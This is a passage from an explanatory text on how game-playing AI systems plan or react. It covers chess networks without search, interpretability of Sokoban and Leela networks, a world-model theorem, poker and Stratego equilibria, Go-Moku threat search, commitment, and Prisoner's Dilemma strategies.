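With a longer word, the same rules work for 20 blocks, which have about 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, and never take more than two moves per block. Ginsberg was right about tables in general, but this table is an exception, as Chapman argued. The rules are short because they refer to "the next block", whichever block that is, much as Pengi's rules refer to the bee it is chasing.

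A tower of blocks is an easy case, because any block in the way can go on the table. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can change the best move. Chess also has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, by John Tromp's estimate, so a reactive player can only be strong if the game has a lot of structure that a network can learn.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a network to imitate Stockfish. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years to produce.

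Their largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million weights. It receives a position and a possible move, and predicts which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value, without working through the opponent's replies. "Amortized" in the title means that the researchers spend computation on search only once, during training.

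The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is right. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. So chess has enough structure for Chapman's argument to work, at least up to a point.

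The network was weaker, however, than the version of Stockfish that had provided the estimates. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which Stockfish would be expected to take about 91% of the points in games between them. The network was also rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its rating was lower against programs than against people because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

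The network had three characteristic weaknesses:

- **Repetition.** A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The network sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a repetition is close.
- **Indecision in won positions.** If several moves all win, they all fall into the top interval, and the network may choose a different winning method each turn without finishing any of them. In one game a smaller version of the network, with 9 million weights, could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that forced mate in five.
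- **Tactical mistakes.** A chess master who looked through the games found that the network occasionally missed a tactic.

Only the tactical mistakes are clear evidence of too little look-ahead. The repetitions come from missing information about the past, and the indecision comes partly from the training data, which gave every forced mate the same value of 100%. However, a player that committed to one winning method would avoid the indecision even with the same data.

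The researchers added a fix for each of the first two problems. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program scores it as a draw. If the network predicts a chance of winning above 99% for each of its five best moves, and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, Stockfish chooses among them. The network's rating against people therefore reflects some help from Stockfish's search in games it had almost won.

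Later work has narrowed the gap between networks that use search and those that don't. Leela's developers reported transformers of similar size that play better than this one with less computation, using a design adapted to chess. But strong play does not show how a network chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. A network with two layers solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles, and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which would help both a network that looks ahead and one that combines many simple patterns. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell which it is doing.

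### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues did this for a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player moves around a small warehouse and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Playing well therefore requires planning ahead, even though there is no opponent.

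The network uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, which has no component for predicting the next state. Their network solved 99% of new levels after a billion training steps, while an agent with a built-in world model for simulating future moves solved 84% under the same conditions. The design has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a calculation it has already begun.

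Bush and colleagues first looked for signs of a plan in these numbers. They used *linear probes*, which are very simple programs that try to predict something from a network's internal activity. Their probes predicted two things about each square:

- whether the player would step onto it later, and if so, from which direction;
- whether the player would push a box off it later, and if so, in which direction.

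Each probe chooses among five answers: up, down, left, right and never. It takes the list g of 32 numbers for a square and gives each answer k a score wₖ · g, multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding the results. It then predicts the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games, where they could check what the player later did, and tested them on another 1,000.

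A probe this simple can't solve Sokoban by itself. To check this, the researchers also trained probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse. So the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When the researchers drew the predictions made from the network's activity as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

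The arrows also showed how the routes developed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once, until they joined up. Searching from both ends is efficient because each search covers only part of the distance. In some levels the network first marked a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others it changed which box it would push to which target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the predicted routes got steadily closer to what the player later did.

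All this could still be a by-product of some other way of choosing moves, so the team tried to change the plan. To make the network represent answer k for a square, they added the probe's weights to the network's own numbers for that square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

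| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network usually followed the plan the researchers had inserted. They also found that these internal plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computation time, which suggests that the extra time helps by improving the plans.

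### How the network builds a route

The researchers in that experiment designed simple levels by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, criticised such levels for rarely needing long-term planning, and tested a similar network on hard levels instead. Their probe predicted the directions of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they tried to change the plan by intervening on a box's direction, the network's action changed as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they tried all the alternative directions and counted any success that did not immediately ruin the level. For the player's own direction, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%. This suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out the player's steps from that.

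The group also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle before making a push it can't undo. Every step carries a small penalty, so circling is wasteful unless the network gains something from the time. Its plan changes about 60% faster while it circles than at other times. When the researchers gave the network extra thinking time before its first step, it circled less and solved more levels. In levels it could solve only with the extra time, it had previously pushed the first box about four steps too early.

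Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, in the sense of forming several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no place where the network stored a value for each plan, but they had low confidence in this conclusion because the network might store values in a form their probes could not detect. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires a system to evaluate its plans. Their main evidence that the network does this was that it replaces bad routes with better ones, but it might do so without estimating the value of either.

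Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and gave a more detailed answer. The network has 96 numbers for each square, and they found that 59 of these mark future movement, mostly in a particular direction. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and the target is in column 5. The network marks "push right" in column 2 and in column 4, next to the target. Its weights then copy the mark to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet in column 3. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue a route straight when it can.

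Walls produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to form. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The weights that copy the marks contain part of a world model, because they represent how each push changes a box's position. The marks also affect whether the network succeeds. When the researchers erased what the network had stored in all 59 numbers from the previous step, its success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

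The team used this understanding to improve the network without retraining it. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on a much larger board its routes faded before they were complete. The team multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40×40 level. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

The Sokoban network evaluates its plans in a limited way. It rejects impossible routes and chooses between conflicting ones, but nobody has found it predicting a final result for each complete plan, as a minimax program does. Its design makes this kind of planning easy to learn, because its internal grid matches the board and most of the action in Sokoban involves neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more common network design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic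 agent could learn to plan in any environment.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Chess is harder for a network to plan in, because a piece can cross the whole board in one move and an opponent replies after each one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of Leela's network that chooses moves, with the search program switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it plays at a Lichess rating above 2600. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares hold important information.

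The team chose puzzles that probably require look-ahead. They removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should already hold information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

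The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the correct move became a bad one. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the numbers for one square from the changed board's run into the original run and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square of the player's following move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square of the immediate move, copying the numbers for the most sensitive other square would on average have reduced it only to about 37%.

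They also found a connection that carries this information back to the present decision. Transformers use components called *attention heads* to pass information between positions, which for Leela are squares. One of these heads often passes information from the square of the following move to the square of the immediate move (from h4 to g6 in the example). The team set this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

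A simple probe predicted the square of the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that have one clearly best line and that Leela solves correctly. In quieter positions, Leela may rely much more on general patterns.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. It used 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two good moves about equally. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other line. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's third move, and weaker traces of the fourth.

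It remains unclear how closely this resembles a search. The opponent's replies had little direct effect in Cruz's tests, although a planner would need to take them into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. How much a future move mattered also depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved, and it mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. But similar parts of the network handled nearer and more distant moves, which would be surprising if it had memorised a separate trick for each. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

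Leela can also find a good move and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which one of Leela's intermediate layers ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

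The network still looked ahead in these positions. Its activity contained future moves, and the link that Jenner and colleagues had found still raised the probability of the correct move. But most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

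This is close to the imaginary tic-tac-toe player that works out that a3 loses but plays it anyway. Leela's calculation influences its choice, but a habit that works well in ordinary games can outweigh the result. The habit doesn't come from a mistake in the training goal. When the team ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. An engine with enough time to search can therefore correct errors that the network can't correct alone.

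### Does a general agent need a world model?

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model without being designed to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. They present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 1991, Brooks argued, in the same spirit as Pengi's creators, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it.

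The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the current state completely.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and it doesn't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be to reach a certain state, to complete up to n such steps in order, or to complete either of two such sequences.
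- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*.

Under these conditions, an observer can work out the probability of every change in the environment from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

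Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent handles goals of up to 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1. The estimate is then off by at most 0.075. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, that limit falls to 0.0075. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have learned an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.022.

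To extract the model, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 30% of the time, and the observer wants to find this number. The agent will push the door ten times, returning to the same place after each attempt. Before it starts, it must choose an action that commits it to one of two goals, either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. The observer repeats this choice with different values of r.

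| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

A perfect agent changes its choice at r = 3, from which the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. More attempts give a more exact estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose internal activity nobody can inspect.

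The result does not hold for an agent that only has to reach its goal on the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. If kicking a door works better than pushing it, the agent should kick it, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals but has no skill at longer ones.

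They also tried the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

It is less clear how much the theorem shows about real players. Chess and Sokoban don't meet its conditions unless starting a new game counts as a move, because a captured piece or a box in a corner can't go back to where it was. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network also pursues only one goal, while the theorem concerns agents that can pursue many. In games such as poker, players can't see the whole state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn there.

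The goals in the proof are also close to being questions about probabilities, so it may seem unsurprising that an agent that handles them well reveals those probabilities. Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of simple goals would work too, and they used a different set in their experiments. But they have not shown that the goals people usually give an agent would be enough.

Rare events are another weak point, and in a game a rare event may decide the result. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps, the model's probability for an event that happens 1% of the time can be off by about 0.015. A model that left the event out completely would still be within that limit.

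The term "world model" can also make the result sound broader than it is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean only a set of probabilities for the next state, and they prove that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

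The theorem limits what a general agent can be ignorant of, but leaves open whether the agent plans or reacts. Suppose Schoppers's universal plan, which is a table, had a separate section for every possible goal, and a planner had filled in the best action for each situation. The table would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover a world model from the actions it lists for the either-or goals. A player that used the table would still never look ahead.

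An agent that succeeds with new goals may still fail under new rules. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In the environment it has learned, an agent can predict what will happen by knowing that two things tend to change together. If someone changes one of them directly, the agent also needs to know which one causes the other.

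## Controlling the game instead of answering the opponent

Minimax assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. This is safe, but it misses chances against a weaker opponent and fails in games where players hide information from each other. It also treats the opponent's replies as something to prepare for, although a player can often influence them.

There are four broad ways to deal with an opponent:

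- Answer its last move.
- Predict its habits and play whatever does best against them.
- Play an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player contest gives the opponent nothing to exploit.
- Change what it will do, by leaving it few acceptable replies or by changing which replies pay off.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

### Exploiting a habit or playing an equilibrium

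In rock-paper-scissors, a player that answers the last move might play paper whenever the opponent has just played rock. An opponent who notices this can play rock, then win the next round with scissors.

A player that studies the opponent's habits can do better. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Player's move | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
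|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with a probability of one third. It averages 0 against any opponent, so it is safe but gains nothing from this opponent's preference for rock. A player can compromise by playing paper in a fifth of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. This earns 0.05 a round while the opponent keeps favoring rock, and loses at most 0.2 a round if the opponent switches.

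Au, Kuter and Nau report in *Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents* that some programs in international rock-paper-scissors contests did much better than the equilibrium strategy by modelling their opponents to predict their moves. They also describe experiments with Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces. Programs played it better when they assumed the opponent moved at random than when they assumed minimax play.

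The case for playing an equilibrium strategy is stronger in more complicated games. Every strategy breaks even against the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, but a poker player who makes mistakes loses money to an equilibrium strategy, even though that strategy doesn't target them. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm add two arguments against trying to exploit opponents. A player that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable, and existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many observations to compete with people outside small games.

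### Finding an equilibrium through regret

Most games are too complicated to work out the equilibrium by hand. Poker programs approximate it with *regret minimisation*. The regret for a move is how much more the player would have earned so far by always playing that move instead of the moves it chose. In the simplest version, the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring moves with negative regret.

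Suppose a player chooses rock in the first round and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. In the second round the player chooses scissors and loses to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

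A program can do this against a copy of itself for millions of rounds. Its strategy may keep changing, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Once that regret is small, neither copy could have done noticeably better with any fixed move, so neither would gain much by departing from its *average* strategy. The two average strategies are therefore close to an equilibrium. This argument applies to two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

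*Counterfactual regret minimisation* extends the method to games with many decisions and hidden cards by keeping separate regrets for each situation. The program simulates a hand of poker, goes back to each of its decisions, and calculates what the other actions would have earned. It can do this because it has access to the strategy of every player in the simulation.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm used a form of this method in Pluribus, which beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. In this game, players bet over four rounds on two private cards and up to five shared ones.

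Pluribus first played against itself for eight days on a single 64-core server, using about $144 of computing time. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, called the *blueprint*. Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches for a better strategy in later rounds.

Ordinary search fails in a game like this. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. If the player's search assumes that the opponent will then play the equilibrium strategy, all three moves have a value of 0. The player may then choose rock every time, and an opponent who notices will answer with paper. The value of a move depends on how often the player would make it, and ordinary search can't account for this because it gives each position a fixed value.

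Pluribus corrects for this in two ways. In its search, each player can play the rest of the hand using the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided strategy then scores badly because opponents can switch to a version that exploits it. Before acting on its real hand, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because if it bet only with its best hands, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet.

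In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, chosen from 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hand. Facebook AI, which worked on the project, said this would be about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 0.032 big blinds per hand.

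Luck in poker makes these margins uncertain. The first has a standard error of 25, so the true figure could be close to zero or twice as high, but both results were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the professionals also had 12 days to look for weaknesses in a strategy that never adapted to them. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady, which suggests that they found none. By contrast, people did learn to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because those programs' methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

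Pluribus has no such guarantee either, because the theory covers only two players. With more players, even an exact equilibrium may not protect anyone. Brown and Sandholm describe a game where several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks its position from a different equilibrium, they may end up side by side. The evidence that Pluribus plays well is therefore its results against people.

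### Stratego

A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 private hands, few enough for a program to consider them all. In the board game Stratego, where each player tries to capture the other's flag, a player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego through self-play, aiming for an approximate equilibrium and using no search. It reached expert level, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. In 2025 Niemeijer played 20 games against a newer program, Ataraxos. He had three weeks to look for a weakness and knew that the program would not adapt, but he won only 1 game, drew 4 and lost 15.

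*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains how Ataraxos works. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent this, training keeps the policy close to random at first and lets it become less random as the updates get smaller. Training the whole system cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million.

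Before each move, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, producing many possible boards. Ataraxos plays out its candidate moves on these boards for up to 40 plies, with its own network moving for both sides, and then adjusts its policy towards the moves that did best. This search raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. A penalty keeps the adjusted policy close to the original. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, far below the rating without search, because the search exploited quirks of the network simulating the opponent that other opponents did not share.

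Players who faced Ataraxos said its opponents always seemed to do what it wanted. But Ataraxos does not study the person it is playing, so this impression of control must come from a strategy that works against many kinds of reply.

Some games with hidden information may not need search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network that learned a real-time war game through self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

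### Forcing moves

An agent playing an equilibrium strategy is prepared for anything the opponent might do, while a forcing move limits the opponent's options, which also makes it easier to look ahead.

Go-Moku is a clear example of this. Two players take turns placing stones on a 15×15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. A *four* is a line of five squares with four of the player's stones and one gap, which the opponent must fill immediately. A *three* threatens to become a row of four with both ends open, which the opponent could not stop. A three usually leaves the opponent two or three replies.

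Strong human Go-Moku players find winning series of threats up to 20 plies long by looking mainly at their own moves. They check the opponent's defences only after finding a promising line. *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search* (Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens) turns this method into an algorithm with two main rules.

The first rule lets the opponent play all of its direct replies to a threat at once. If a three allows three defences, the program puts the opponent's stones on all three squares. If the attack still works, the choice of defence does not matter, so the program can search a single line instead of a branching tree.

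Second, each new threat must use the stone that made the previous one. This stops the program from switching between unrelated parts of the board.

In one example position, Black has stones at a15, b15 and c15, at f14 and g13, and at i9 and i10. Black plays i11, which makes a three in column i. White may answer at i7, i8 or i12, so the program places White stones on all three. Black then plays e15, which makes two fours at once. Black can now complete five in the top row at d15 or on the diagonal from e15 to i11 at h12. White can block only one of these, so Black wins.

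The complete search tree for this position has 24 entries. In a similar position, where Black can make a four in 16 places, there are about ten million ways to play a series of eight fours. A conventional program may have to search thousands of them, even if it recognises repeated positions.

Allis and colleagues compared their method with a conventional program, Polygon, on 12 test positions. In the nine that their method solved, Polygon, using similar knowledge of the game, examined 3 to 87 times as many positions. The counts aren't exactly comparable, because the programs generate moves differently. The method missed a win in each of the other three positions because it gives the opponent several stones at once, which can make a working attack appear to fail. A slower search found these wins.

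This combination allowed their program, Victoria, to solve Go-Moku. To prove that the first player, Black, can always win, a program has to find only one good move for Black in each position, but it has to refute every reply by White, and early in the game there are more than 200. Victoria therefore looked for quiet moves with a hidden threat, where Black would have a winning series of threats if White passed. White then has to interfere with that series, which usually leaves between 10 and 50 replies to check.

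The calculation ran overnight on ten workstations. The finished proof for the basic rules contains 138,790 positions, and its longest line ends after 35 plies. In the terminology of the ICGA's *Go-moku family of games*, this *weakly* solves the game, since it gives a winning strategy from the opening position but not the right move in every position.

A forcing move can also help the opponent. In the tic-tac-toe example, O's threat from the corner forced X onto the square that won X the game. Strong chess engines often keep their threats in reserve. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) compared tension, meaning how closely the pieces attacked and defended one another, in 1,200 grandmaster games and 1,200 engine games. Tension peaked higher in the human games, partly because of memorised openings, but the engines sustained it for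 longer, and the grandmasters exchanged pieces and simplified sooner.

### Commitment

A player can also influence an opponent by committing to a course of action. In the game below, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| Leader's choice | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
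| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which gives it 1 more than Down in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader can commit to Down, and the follower knows it. The follower's best response is Right, which gives the leader 3. The leader gains by committing to a move that is worse for it in both columns, because the commitment changes which column the follower chooses.

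Committing to a random choice is better still. If the leader commits to tossing a coin between Up and Down, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and plays Right, the leader gets an average of 3.5. The leader can avoid relying on the tie-break by committing to play Up 49% of the time, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and still gives the leader an average of 3.49.

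The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied this kind of advantage in 1934, in the case of a firm that commits to a level of production before its rival. The advantage depends on the follower believing the commitment. Once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would earn more by switching to Up, so a promise alone to play Down may not be convincing. If the leader commits to a random strategy, the follower has to know the probabilities. It can learn them from a published program or a long record of play, but not from a single move.

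The follower can also respond by misleading the leader about its own payoffs. It gets only 0.5 under the coin toss, but if it convinces the leader that it will always play Left, the leader's best choice is Up and the follower gets 1.

Committing to a random strategy gives no extra advantage in a two-player zero-sum game. A player can announce that it will choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the announcement neither helps nor harms the player. Commitment is useful in games where both players can gain from the same outcome.

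### Repeated games

In a repeated game, a player can influence the opponent through rewards and punishments. In the standard example, the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

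Repeating the game changes this, because the opponent can respond in the next round. The strategy *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose an opponent copies the player's previous move 90% of the time. Always cooperating against it earns an average of 2.7 points a round, while always defecting earns 1.4. A player that looks ahead therefore cooperates to keep the opponent cooperating, whereas one that considers only the current round defects.

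Au and colleagues describe a program, DBS, that plans in this way. It estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and uses these estimates to plan 60 rounds ahead. It then makes one move and plans again.

DBS competed in a tournament where one move in ten was accidentally changed. Such accidents can lead two tit-for-tat players into long cycles of retaliation. When a normally predictable opponent did something unexpected, DBS waited for more evidence before deciding that the opponent had changed. Versions of DBS took seven of the top ten places among 165 entries. The two programs that placed higher had teammates that recognised them and sacrificed points to help them.

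### Setting the terms of the game

DBS adapts to its opponent. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can instead fix a relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does.

Call the players X and Y. X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only X did, p₃ after only Y did, and p₄ after both defected. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with each of these outcomes in a very long game. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Its strategy also determines this share, because each round follows an earlier one:

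v₁ + v₂ = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

Moving everything to one side gives

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

This is true whatever Y does. The players' average scores are also sums over the four outcomes:

s(X) = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄

s(Y) = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

X can therefore choose its probabilities so that the left side of the equation becomes a combination of the two scores, which gives

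α s(X) + β s(Y) + γ = 0

X can choose any α, β and γ that keep p₁ to p₄ between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson derived the result from a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers. These strategies make the determinant equal to zero, so Press and Dyson called them *zero-determinant strategies*.

One use is extortion. Both players get 1 if they always defect. If X wants its gain above 1 to be three times Y's, it aims for s(X) − 1 = 3(s(Y) − 1). For each outcome of a round, X subtracts the right side from the left and multiplies the result by 1/26, which is small enough to keep the probabilities in range. X then adds this number to 1 if it cooperated in the last round, or to 0 if it defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next.

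| Last round | Difference | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

If Y always defects, both players end up with 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the scores are 3.73 for X and 1.91 for Y. That is the best Y can do, although Y would get 3 if both players always cooperated. A longer memory would not help Y, because Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory has the same effect as some strategy that also remembers one round.

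X can also fix Y's average score. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, X holds it at exactly 2, however Y plays. X can't fix its own score this way. Tit for tat also belongs to the family, as an extortion strategy with a factor of 1, which gives both players the same score.

Extortion works best on an opponent that only tries to increase its own score. In Press and Dyson's simulations, player X demanded five times the gain of its opponent, Y, while Y changed its strategy in small steps. Y ended up cooperating fully in every run, though Press and Dyson had no proof that this must always happen.

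An opponent that understands what X is doing can refuse to cooperate. In the example with factor 3, Y loses at most 0.91 points a round by defecting, while X loses up to 2.73. The game then becomes a bargaining problem in which X proposes an unfair split and Y may reject it. Refusal works only if X is watching and willing to change its strategy. Otherwise, Y lowers its own score for nothing.

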